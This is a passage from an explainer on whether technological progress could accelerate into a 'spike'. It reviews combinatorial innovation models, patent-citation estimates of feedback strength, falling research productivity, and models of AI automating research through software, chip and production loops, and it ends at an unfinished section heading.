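With 12 objects, after about 180 steps of steady growth, the explosion is only about 40 steps away, but the growth rate has risen by just 0.03 percentage points, too little to detect in noisy data. Cortês and colleagues conclude that the timing of such an explosion is essentially impossible to predict until it has begun.

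A long exponential trend is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay exponential. It isn't evidence that an explosion is coming either, since ordinary exponential growth would produce the same trend. The share of new objects that come from combinations would give earlier warning than the total number of objects, because that share triples as the total grows from 10 to 12, while the growth rate hardly changes. Forecasting an explosion would require measuring where inventions come from as well as how many there are.

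### What the equation leaves out

The equation counts kinds of object, regardless of how useful they are. A success rate can exclude combinations that fail, but a trivial gadget still counts as much as the steam engine. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) deal with this in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* by assuming that every new good raises the value of output, since people would not otherwise divert work and materials to make it. This is reasonable for goods that people keep producing, but it doesn't follow that a thousand new goods raise output a thousand times as much as one.

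The model also omits the number of inventors. With a fixed success rate, a million times as many combinations yield a million times as many inventions, even if there are no more people to develop them. In Weitzman's model, the research budget prevents this. Cortês and colleagues propose a logistic version, in which a limited number of inventors slows growth as the number of objects rises, but they leave it for future work.

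Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, built a version of this kind:

dx/dt = ax(1 − x)[(1 + αx)^n − 1]

Here x is the number of objects as a fraction of a ceiling, a sets the pace, α is the success rate and n is the largest number of objects that people can combine. The term (1 − x) slows growth near the ceiling, as in the ordinary logistic equation. The number of objects grows more slowly at first than on an ordinary S-curve, then rises abruptly and levels off at the ceiling.

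Andrecut then added a stock of resources, such as energy or skilled people, that innovation uses up. In the simulations, the sudden rise still happens if the resources renew quickly, at a rate of 0.2. At 0.1, innovation and resources rise and fall in cycles, like populations of predators and prey, and at 0.075 innovation collapses. Andrecut did not fit the model to data, so these rates don't correspond to any real economy.

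### Fitting the models to output and patents

Koppl and colleagues applied the equation to world output from AD 1 to 2015. In their model, output depends on the number of kinds of goods, capital and population. They allowed combinations of up to four goods and gave each combination a small, constant chance of success. They argued that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, such as British institutions or culture, because people had been tinkering in the same way for at least 200,000 years and a takeoff was bound to happen somewhere.

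The simulated curve resembles the historical one, but this is a weak test because Koppl and colleagues chose some of the parameters to make the model fit, including the starting number of kinds of goods (50 or 88). They also took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it. Population has risen more than 40-fold since AD 1, with its own sharp upturn, so part of the simulated rise in output came from the population data.

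The claim that takeoff was inevitable also doesn't explain when and where it happened, which is what historians most want to know. Koppl and colleagues accept that rulers who seize inventions lower the chance of success, but argue that even a very low chance eventually leads to takeoff. They retell a Roman story in which the emperor has a craftsman killed for inventing unbreakable glass, for fear that it would make gold worthless. In their equation, halving the chance roughly doubles the wait, so institutions could shift the takeoff by many thousands of years. Koppl and colleagues make no forecast, and say that explaining the past is the easier task.

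Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted versions of the equation to several datasets. For population they allowed only pairs, because reproduction involves two people, and for historical milestones they allowed combinations of any size. A good fit is less impressive because they could choose a form for each dataset. The population model implies growth of about 120 million people a year, but actual growth in 2020–2023 was about 75 million a year. Bellina and colleagues describe these figures as consistent, although the model's figure is 60 percent too high.

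Their dates for a singularity are 2048 for world output, 2058 for milestones and 2084 for population. A second list of milestones gives 2016, which had already passed. They warn that such dates depend heavily on where the data end. The discrete version of the milestone model has no singularity. It puts the next two milestones around 2045 and 2065, on either side of the continuous version's singularity.

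Patents are a more direct record of invention, and their number has grown exponentially since about 1900. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) compares American patents with a model in which inventions combine in pairs. The simple model gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, so the paper adds features to match the record. One is ageing, which makes old inventions less likely to enter new combinations and can remove the singularity. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of invention, since a change in the patent office's management once caused a drop.

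*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) analyzes the technology codes that examiners assign to each American patent. It finds that invention proceeds mainly through new combinations of existing codes, while new codes appear much more slowly. In the two-scale model, once combinations supply half of all new objects, an explosion is only a few steps away. American patents have instead grown exponentially for more than a century, so the model doesn't describe them well, although codes are only a rough substitute for its objects. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) finds that the mathematics of combination models is well developed, but that the empirical support for them is limited and often inconclusive.

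Bellina and colleagues reproduce the exponential growth in patents without ageing by treating codes as the ingredients and patents as the products. In their model, the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes grew by a roughly constant amount each year until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time. In the adjacent-possible equation, every new object immediately becomes an ingredient, but the patent fit implies that by 2020 there were about 821 new patents for each new code. For patents to explode in this model, new codes would have to arrive faster and faster.

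## What patents and research budgets show about mutual acceleration, 2016 to 2021

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so patent records show which fields of technology draw on which others. From 2016, several research groups used these records to measure how strongly progress in one field speeds up the rest. Fields that draw on each other tend to grow together. The most direct estimate puts the feedback strength between 0.85 and 0.94, slightly below the spike threshold of 1. Research budgets also suggest a value below 1, because it has taken more and more research to keep technologies such as computer chips improving at a constant rate.

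### Fields grow with the fields they cite

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used 9.83 million US patents granted from 1836 to 2017, grouped into about 650 fields by the patent office's codes. For each field, they calculated the share of its citations that went to each other field. They then compared the field's growth in patenting with the average growth in the fields it cited, giving more weight to the ones it cited most.

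Between 2000 and 2010, fields usually grew quickly if the fields they cited did too. When Pichler and colleagues randomly redirected the citations a thousand times, the correlation fell to about zero. With the actual citations, the correlation was clear even for growth over a single year, and it tended to rise between 1947, when good citation records begin, and 2017.

To explain the pattern, they used this equation:

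dKᵢ/dt = θᵢ × Rᵢ^α × ∏ Kⱼ^(βWᵢⱼ)

- Kᵢ is the stock of knowledge in field i, and Rᵢ is the research effort there.
- θᵢ reflects how easy the field is to advance.
- α is the percentage by which new knowledge rises when research effort rises by 1 percent.
- Wᵢⱼ is the share of field i's citations that go to field j. A field can cite itself, and the shares add up to 1.
- ∏ means that the contributions of all the fields multiply each other.
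- β is the feedback strength of the whole network.

If β is below 1 and research effort in field i grows at a steady rate λᵢ, growth settles at

gᵢ = αλᵢ + β × (average growth of the fields that i cites)

where the average includes field i itself.

Pichler and colleagues give an example with two technologies, setting both α and β to 0.5. Research effort grows by 2 percent a year in the first and 5 percent in the second. In the unlinked case, each technology uses only its own knowledge, and in the linked case, each draws half its knowledge from the other. The last two rows show what happens if the growth of research effort in the first technology rises to 4 percent a year.

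| | Growth if unlinked (% a year) | Growth if linked (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| First technology, effort growing 2% | 2 | 2.75 |
| Second technology, effort growing 5% | 5 | 4.25 |
| First technology, effort growing 4% | 4 | 4.25 |
| Second technology, effort still growing 5% | 5 | 4.75 |

With the link, extra research on the first technology also speeds up the second. But the average growth of the two rises from 3.5 to 4.5 percent with or without the link. The link spreads growth between the technologies without adding to it, because β is 0.5 in both cases. Readers can therefore infer little about a spike from dense citations unless they also know β.

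### The estimates and what they imply

Pichler and colleagues estimated β from patent growth over periods of one, five and ten years. The last column of the table, calculated from their equation, shows how long growth of 5 percent a year would take to fall to 2.5 percent if research effort stopped rising.

| Period | Estimated feedback strength | Years for growth to halve at constant effort |
|---|---|---|
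| 1 year | 0.85 | 133 |
| 5 years | 0.93 | 286 |
| 10 years | 0.94 | 333 |

All three values are below the threshold, so growth would eventually fade to zero if research effort stopped rising, but the last column shows that it would fade very slowly. With a strength of 0.94, technology could appear to grow exponentially for a century after research budgets stopped growing.

A small error could move an estimate of 0.94 across the threshold of 1, but even at a strength of 1.02, growth would take 500 years to rise from 5 to 10 percent a year. A spike within decades would require a strength well above 1, and these estimates don't show that for technology as a whole.

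#### The threshold for many technologies

The equation gives every field the same total dependence on existing knowledge, so the threshold is 1 however the citations are arranged. Real fields probably differ. Suppose two technologies depend only on each other. A 1 percent rise in the second raises the output of new knowledge in the first by a percent, and a 1 percent rise in the first raises output in the second by b percent. Growth explodes if a times b is more than 1:

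- If a is 0.5 and b is 1.5, the product is 0.75 and growth fades, although one of the links is above 1.
- If a is 0.5 and b is 3, the product is 1.5 and both technologies reach a singularity, although one of the links is weak.

In a single loop of several technologies, the product of all the links has to exceed 1. When many loops overlap, the threshold of 1 applies instead to the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which measures how strongly the network as a whole reinforces itself. In Pichler and colleagues' equation, this eigenvalue is β.

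The average could therefore be below 1 even if a small group of technologies were above 1. If ten fields out of 650 reinforced one another with a strength of 1.2 and the rest had a strength of 0.9, a single estimate for all fields would come out near 0.9. Growth in the ten would still accelerate, and they would eventually speed up every field that depended on them. The estimates are good evidence about a typical field, but they can't rule out a stronger loop in a particular field such as computing.

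### How reliable the estimates are

Linked fields can grow together because something else affects them all. A boom in mobile phones, for example, would raise patenting in screens, batteries and radio chips at the same time, even if none of them helped the others. The test with random citations can't rule this out, because related fields are the ones likely to share a market. The main equation also has a constant for each field but none for each year, so if patents rose everywhere because the patent office cleared a backlog, the estimated feedback would include some of that rise. Both problems make the estimate of β too large.

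The estimate of β could also be too low. Pichler and colleagues assumed that every field had settled into steady growth, which is possible only if β is below 1. Their statistical method scores each candidate value of β, and the score drops to minus infinity as β approaches 1, so a search that starts below 1 can't cross it. If the true value were 1.02, the method could still return a value slightly below 1. The margin of error around their estimate of 0.94 is less than 0.02, but it also assumes steady growth, so it isn't independent evidence that β is below 1.

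They also held the set of fields fixed, using the latest version of the patent office's codes, so they ignored the arrival of breakthrough technologies. In the models of the adjacent possible, new kinds of object cause the explosion, so a model with a fixed list of fields can't produce a spike in that way.

Patents also don't measure performance directly, although this may matter less than it seems. If performance rose with the square or cube of the stock of patents, the feedback strength measured in performance would be different but would stay on the same side of 1. The answer changes if each patent improves performance by a fixed percentage, as in Moravec's first equations. Steady exponential growth in patents would then produce double exponential growth in performance. But performance usually improves only exponentially, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using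 design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016). The long-run acceleration that Nagy and colleagues found in information technology is an exception.

#### Forecasting with the network

Pichler and colleagues also tested the model's forecasts. They fitted it to the years up to 2002, forecast patenting in each field from 2003 to 2017, and compared the results with standard forecasts that use only a field's own past.

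Given the actual future growth of the cited fields, the network model had an average error 28 percentage points smaller than that of the standard forecasts, and it did better in 86 percent of fields. Nobody has that information in advance, so this result mainly confirms that linked fields move together. In a fairer test, which used only information available in 2002, the average gain was about 20 points. The model did better in 63 percent of fields and significantly worse in 18 percent.

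A gain of 20 points is impressive for something as erratic as patent growth. Some of it may come from averaging, since combining noisy data from related fields often improves a forecast even when the fields don't influence each other. Forecasting was also harder because β was close to 1, which makes small errors grow as they pass around the network. Pichler and colleagues therefore followed chains of citations for only three steps.

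### Which way the help flows

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, dealt better with the problem of common causes. They mapped the citations between fields in 1975–1994, then used the map to predict each field's patenting in 1995–2004 from earlier patenting in the "upstream" fields it cites. They used only upstream patents that came at least a year before the patents being predicted.

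One example compares nuclear and X-ray technology with chemical coatings, two fields with similar patenting rates in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, and coatings relied to a similar degree on a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies. In the following decade, electrical measuring grew much more slowly than the chemical group. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

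Across 1.8 million patents, upstream patenting accounted for 55 percent of the differences in patenting between fields. Much of this is simply because large fields stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field with its own long-run level and removed changes common to all fields in a given year, upstream patenting still explained 14 percent of the variation. When the patenting they expected from upstream rose 10 percent, actual patenting tended to rise about 8.5 percent across 36 broad fields, and 3 to 4 percent across 353 narrower ones.

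Acemoglu and colleagues tried predicting a technology's patenting from growth in the fields it cites (upstream fields) and from growth in the fields that cite it, and found that upstream fields played the central role. If shared booms were the whole explanation, both should predict patenting equally well. The difference is fairly strong evidence that knowledge flows from one field to another, although a boom that reached upstream fields first could produce the same pattern.

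The result can't be converted into a feedback strength, even though 8.5 percent per 10 percent looks like the estimate of 0.85. Acemoglu and colleagues removed the changes common to all fields. This protected their result from backlogs and similar shocks, but it also removed any general acceleration, which is what a spike would be. They can therefore show that one field gets ahead of another because the fields it draws on did well, but not how fast all fields advance together.

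Most citations in the network stay within the same field, and twenty upstream classes supply about 80 percent of a typical class's outside citations. The ten most important upstream classes have a clear effect on that class's patenting, but the effect fades beyond those ten. The citation network changes slowly, with a correlation above 0.8 between networks 20 years apart. A spike would require advances to reach all of technology, and in such a local network they have to spread from neighbour to neighbour. The findings hold when any single broad field is removed, but not when all the computer and communications fields are removed, so much of the evidence that fields help each other may be about computing.

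*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) compared the wording of 6.5 million patents from 1976 to 2021. Comparing wording avoids some problems with citations, which have become more frequent over time and which applicants sometimes leave out for strategic reasons. A burst of invention in neighbouring sectors raised a sector's own patenting within about five years, and then the effect died away. Stronger connections to the rest of the network took more than five years to have an effect, but it lasted longer. The short-lived effect of the bursts suggests that feedback was not well above the threshold, because feedback that strong should set off larger and larger bursts elsewhere.

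### Groups of technologies that reinforce each other

For technologies to speed each other up, the help one gives another must eventually return to it, possibly through several other fields. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, searched for such loops in patents from more than 3,000 regions in 39 countries. They drew a link from one technology to another if regions strong in the first later became strong in the second more often than chance would predict.

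They looked for an autocatalytic set, an idea from biology for a group in which every member gets help from at least one other member, so that the group can sustain itself. In their simplest equation, each technology's growth rate is the sum of the levels of the technologies that help it. If A helps B and B helps C, but nothing helps A, then A stays constant, B grows in a straight line and C grows with the square of time. If C also helps A, all three grow exponentially.

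In 1980 the set consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy. By 2010 it covered about half of the 121 technology classes, and electrical technologies had become its most important part. The set's share of patents rose from about 10 percent in the early 1980s to almost 80 percent in the last ten years of the data. At the start, the average class in the set had twice as many patents as a class outside it, and by 2011 it had ten times as many.

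These figures make it likely that loops between technologies are common and have spread. They don't prove that the loops caused the extra patents. Firms with large research budgets may enter many related fields, which would create both the patents and the links. Later years also have more data, which makes links easier to detect.

The loops are also compatible with ordinary exponential growth. In the equation, a fixed set of loops produces growth at a constant rate, as proportional help does. The growth rate would rise while new links were forming, and Napolitano and colleagues did find that the network became more tightly connected. But 121 classes can form only a limited number of links, and the total number of American patents has grown roughly exponentially over the long run.

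### Some technologies improve much faster than others

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, used performance records for 30 technologies to look for features of patents that predict how fast a technology improves. Magee was also one of the researchers whose data Nagy and colleagues used. Some of the features were based on centrality, a family of ways to rank how important each point in a network is (MIT News). The best predictor was the centrality of the patents cited by a technology's patents, which accounted for 64 percent of the variation in improvement rates.

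This evidence helps fill a gap in the other studies because it concerns performance, not just the number of patents. Technologies that draw on the best-connected knowledge tend to improve fastest, as one would expect if knowledge from other fields helped them. The direction of cause and effect is still uncertain, because a technology's rapid improvement could make the inventions it uses more central.

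Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee then applied the method to 1,757 technologies, covering nearly all US patents. According to a summary by ITIF (2020), an American think tank, more than 60 percent of the technologies improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, so their performance takes about six years or longer to double. The slowest, a group of devices for removing hair and wrinkles, improves by 1.9 percent a year. The fastest, software for managing computer networks, improves by more than 200 percent. Nearly all these rates are predictions from centrality, so they aren't further evidence that centrality matters.

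Basnet and Magee suggest why the rates differ so much. In their model, inventors in every field combine ideas from a shared and growing pool. The Wright brothers, for example, saw from cycling that a pilot has to balance an aircraft actively, learned from birds how to tilt the wings, and took the idea of twisting them from the vanes of windmills. Science and technology also advance each other. Better lenses made better telescopes, which led to discoveries in astronomy, and new science gives inventors new effects to use. In the model, the growth of the pool explains why most technologies improve exponentially.

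How much a technology gains from the pool of ideas depends on its design. Engineers can change one part of a computer chip without disturbing much of the rest. In an engine or a power system, parts often do several jobs at once and produce side effects such as waste heat, so an idea that improves one part can make another work worse. Physical scaling also matters. For instance, doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its costs by about 40 percent. The measured rates of improvement that Basnet and Magee set out to explain range from 3 to 65 percent a year.

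When technologies improve at different rates, the slow ones hold back anything that needs both. Suppose half the cost of a product comes from a part that gets a third cheaper each year, and half from a part that gets 2 percent cheaper. The total cost falls by 18 percent in the first year but by less than 3 percent in the eleventh, because almost all the remaining cost is in the slow part. A fast-improving part, such as computing, can keep getting cheaper at the same rate while contributing less and less to the fall in total cost.

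### More research for the same growth

Patent networks show that fields help each other, but the cost of progress provides a more direct check on whether the help is strong enough. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so it falls if the number of researchers rises and the growth rate doesn't.

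Moore's law is the clearest case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the time Bloom and colleagues studied it, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore had to grow by about 7 percent a year to keep progress at the same pace. They found falling research productivity everywhere they looked, in a range of industries, products and firms. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews their results and related evidence from other papers.

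The chip figures allow a rough estimate of feedback strength. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies the number of transistors by about a million. If new knowledge is proportional to research effort, an 18-fold rise in effort over that time implies a strength of about 0.8, which is close to the estimates from patents even though the data are different. This figure includes any help chip designers got from better computers and other fields, so even one of the best examples of a technology that helps to improve itself was below the threshold.

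With a strength of 0.8, as with weak help, the same number of researchers produce more new knowledge each year, but the growth rate falls. Suppose a field has 1,000 units of knowledge and its researchers add 100 in a year, which is 10 percent growth. Later, when the field has 2,000 units, the same number of researchers add 174 in a year, which is 8.7 percent growth.

#### Objections

Chip companies also spend research money on things other than fitting more transistors onto a chip, so the measured rise in effort may be too large. But the estimate of feedback strength isn't very sensitive to this. If only a third of the measured increase was real, effort rose sixfold and the strength would be 0.87. The strength would reach 1 only if the research effort behind Moore's law had stayed constant for forty years.

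Firms may also have become worse at research, in which case ideas need not be scarcer. That would improve the outlook, because firms can reorganise but can't change a natural scarcity of ideas. However, a decline inside American firms would not easily explain the same pattern abroad, which Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found in a follow-up study cited by Nintil, a blog on science and technology.

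The main recent challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), who followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Patents per unit of research spending rose. A firm's productivity also grew faster when its patenting did, and this link stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth unconnected with patents fell. Fort and colleagues conclude that research is as useful as ever and slow economic growth must have other causes.

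This conflicts with Bloom and colleagues less than the title suggests. If each patent represents a fixed amount of knowledge, patents per unit of research correspond to the rise from 100 to 174 in the example above, while Bloom and colleagues' measure corresponds to the fall from 10 percent to 8.7 percent. Both can happen at once when the feedback strength is between 0 and 1. Fort and colleagues' evidence weakens the argument that slow economic growth implies weak feedback. It has less bearing on Moore's law, where the output is a count of transistors.

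*Below the Surface* (2026) cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that American research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or about 5 percent a year. If the level of technology, measured by its effect on economic output, rose threefold in that time, the implied feedback strength for the whole economy is about −2.4, compared with 0.8 for chips. Most of that gap comes from the choice of units, because the economy-wide estimate counts the growth of knowledge as threefold and the chip estimate counts it as millionfold. The comparison is useful mainly for showing that both values are below 1.

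Researchers also disagree about whether inventions have become less original. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this research, begins with a 2017 study of 2.9 million US patents by Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith. Their index rates a patent as disruptive if later patents cite it without also citing its predecessors, and it declined between 1977 and 2005. Critics object to how the index is defined and used, while other researchers have defended the finding. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that falling research productivity is also disputed, and that the alternative explanations have been criticized too. The index is a poor measure of how strongly technologies speed each other up, because an invention that builds closely on its predecessors can still help many other fields.

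Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues found that sectors have come to depend on each other more in recent decades. Research productivity fell over the same period, so a loss of connection between fields is unlikely to explain the rising cost of progress.

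## Models with AI as a researcher, 2017 to 2026

In most models of technological progress, research effort comes from outside the technology, because people do the research and must be trained and paid. AI that can do research changes this, because improving the AI adds researchers. The extra effort can make feedback strong enough to cause a spike where it was too weak before. In the simplest models, two technologies that would each slow down alone can speed up together. Critics reply that research also needs resources that AI can't increase as quickly, such as computing power for experiments. Existing estimates are too rough to show which side is right.

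### When better technology means more researchers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018, first circulated in 2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones added AI to standard growth equations. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, after looms, steam engines and computers, with machines taking over one task after another. In their models, AI helps to make ideas as well as goods, which raises the question of whether it could produce a singularity.

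The change is easiest to see if we write research effort into the feedback equation:

dA/dt = k × E^α × A^r

The new term is research effort, E. As in the patent model, α measures how strongly new knowledge responds to effort. It is usually at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the number of AI researchers grows in step with A, so that E = cA. Then

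dA/dt = kc^α × A^(r + α)

The exponent of effort adds to the feedback strength, so growth accelerates if r + α is above 1. Ord works through the same substitution and notes that Solomonoff and Moravec made it much earlier for AI that speeds up Moore's law.

For Moore's law, the rising number of chip researchers implied a feedback strength of about 0.8, assuming that α is 1. If effort had grown in step with chip performance, the strength of the whole loop would have been 1.8. With the same growth in effort, an α of only 0.2 would raise any of the patent estimates, which range from 0.85 to 0.94, above 1. Evidence that feedback is too weak at constant effort therefore doesn't rule out a spike driven by AI. But the substitution assumes that AI can do all the work, which is a much stronger claim than that AI is useful to researchers.

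In Ord's version, A measures how efficiently AI runs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, though each is no smarter than before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also become more intelligent.

#### The returns condition

Forecasters often state the threshold in terms of returns to research, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the equation, returns equal α/(1 − r), so they are above 1 when r + α is above 1. For Moore's law, returns are about 5.

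Suppose returns are 1.2 and α is 1. Each doubling of the technology then takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the work takes about 0.89 times as long (1.78 ÷ 2). With returns of 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and about 1.19 times as long.

| Returns to research | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
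|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 2.5 years |

Returns determine whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on α. If duplicated work reduced α to 0.5, growth with returns of 1.2 would still accelerate, but each doubling would take only 6% less time than the last.

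### Software, chip technology and chip production

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) applied this condition to three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and better ways to use existing models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run chip factories and do the mining and transport that supply them.

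The table combines their estimates with the time lags and physical limits in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a companion report. "Room" is the factor by which each loop could raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency).

| Loop | Main time lag | Estimated returns | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
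|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 1.2 | 50% | A trillion |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 4 | 65% | A million |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Above 1 | 80% | 100,000 |

The percentages apply only if AI has already taken over the work in question, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow it down. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe their method as rough.

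The software figure starts from studies of how much less computing a task needs as methods improve. These gave returns of about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for another kind of problem-solving program. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden adjusted upwards for gains in what AI can do and downwards for scarce computing, and arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the table of doublings, that range corresponds to anything from almost no progress to a thousandfold improvement in two and a half years.

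Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill started their estimate for chip technology from historical returns of about 5, in line with the figure for Moore's law. They cut this to 3 because thinking is only part of chip research, which also needs equipment. They then doubled it to 6 because better chips can run more AI researchers and train more capable ones. Finally, they lowered it to about 4 because easy improvements run out. Each step is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on judgement, unlike the fairly solid historical figure. Some experts also think chips are approaching the fundamental limits of current technology.

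The case for chip production rests on argument, not measurement. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which gives returns of 1. Better robot designs would raise returns above 1, while scarce raw materials would lower them. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models of advanced AI found that self-reproducing machines would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone. Growth can therefore become very fast without becoming superexponential if robots multiply at a steady rate.

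Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that people pass from master to apprentice. Building factories requires robots that can do a wide range of manual work.

#### Lags and limits

Forethought's estimate of how far software could improve is a guess with two parts. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computing for its training as a human brain uses to learn, so matching the brain's efficiency would provide a 100,000-fold improvement. Forethought guesses that software could then improve by another factor of 10 million. The limit for chips comes from the physics of energy use in computation, but the current type of chip allows only about a hundredfold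 of the possible millionfold improvement. The limit for production is the energy that people could collect on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion.

If software returns stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took three months, software would use up its room for improvement in a little over two years. The last doubling would take about a day, close to the maximum speed that Forethought considers conceivable. This pattern is unlikely to hold throughout, because returns must fall as software nears its limits and a new model currently takes months to train. Some improvements to finished models can be tested within a day, but these would eventually run out. Ord's argument about cycle times implies that the growth rate would stop rising once the cycle could get no shorter, perhaps long before software reached its physical limit.

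### Two weak loops that are strong together

Suppose that software and chip technology each have returns of only 0.6. AI does the research in both fields, with a fixed share of its effort going to each, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to effective compute. Let R be the cumulative research effort. With all three quantities starting at 1,

software efficiency = R^0.6

chip performance = R^0.6

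effective compute = R^0.6 × R^0.6 = R^1.2

If only software or only chips improve, doubling R raises effective compute 1.52-fold. The AI workforce then grows more slowly than the work it has to do, so each doubling of effective compute takes 1.59 times as long as the last. If both improve, doubling R raises effective compute 1.52 × 1.52 = 2.3-fold. Returns are then 1.2, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last.

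This is the claim behind the Spike in its clearest form. Neither technology could accelerate alone, so the acceleration comes entirely from their interaction. In the patent model, links between fields only spread growth among them, because each field's total dependence on existing knowledge was fixed. Here the links add to the total, because a better chip and a better program each multiply the work AI researchers can do.

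The example leaves out the different delays before software and hardware improvements take effect. A better program can run on every existing chip almost at once, while a better chip design helps only after a factory has made enough of the new chips. For a year or more, the software loop might run alone, with returns of 0.6, and slow down. The two loops would still accelerate eventually, but at the pace of chip manufacturing.

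Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add up returns in the same way. They put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for the software and chip technology loops combined, and at 90 percent for all three loops combined. If the loops' chances were independent, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one of software and chip technology would accelerate by itself, even before counting cases where two weak loops succeed together. The 75 percent figure is lower because the loops share risks. For example, if extra intelligence turns out to be of little use in research, all the loops will be weak.

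Forethought describes three ways in which the loops might combine:

- Software and chip technology are too weak, and acceleration begins slowly once robots build the factories.
- Software improves very quickly by a factor of about a thousand and then stalls, and the chip loops take over later.
- Software improves at least a millionfold within months and shortens the lags in the chip loops, so that they speed up before software slows down.

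The last of these is closest to Broderick's picture, because progress in one technology shortens the others' cycles. In the second, an observer could easily mistake the stall for the end of the whole process.

#### Money as another loop

Better AI can also speed up AI progress by earning a company more money to buy chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues included both this economic loop and the technological one in their 2026 model of linked research fields. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other fields produced a singularity within six years.

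Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, wrote a version of the condition for AI companies. The contributions of three channels must add up to more than 1:

- Better AI improves the algorithms.
- Better AI brings in money for more training compute and data.
- Better AI brings in money for more computing to use in research.

If the first contributed 0.7, the second 0.2 and the third 0.15, the total would be 1.05 and growth would accelerate, although the algorithms alone would fall well short. The economic channels are slower because customers must buy the product before the company can order more chips. AI companies also now pay for much of their computing with investors' money, so their budgets depend on what investors expect as well as on what the technology earns.

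The six-year result is striking mainly because it requires so little automation outside software. It is weaker as a forecast of timing, because it assumes software research is already fully automated. It shows how several modest feedback loops can add up, given the assumed returns.

### The slowest input

Aghion and colleagues had already identified the main counterargument, which comes from the economist William Baumol. Growth comes to depend less on what AI does well than on what is essential and hard to improve, as happens with products that combine fast-improving and slow-improving parts.

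In AI research, the input that limits progress may be computing for experiments, since researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before could therefore test few of their ideas.

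The effect depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Suppose both are equally important at first and computing for experiments stays fixed. If thought is a fairly good replacement, research effort might rise with the square root of AI labour. If it is a poor one, effort might follow 2/(1/L + 1/X), where L is AI labour and X is computing for experiments.

| AI labour | Research effort if thought replaces experiments fairly well | Research effort if it replaces them poorly | Rise in effort from 1% more labour in the poor case |
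|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.0001% |

In the poor case, no amount of AI labour can more than double research effort. AI's contribution to feedback strength almost disappears, and so does the reason to expect a spike. At the start, however, 1 percent more labour adds 0.5 percent to effort in both cases, so a company that measured the benefit of AI researchers at that stage could not tell which case it was in.

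#### Can better software remove the bottleneck?

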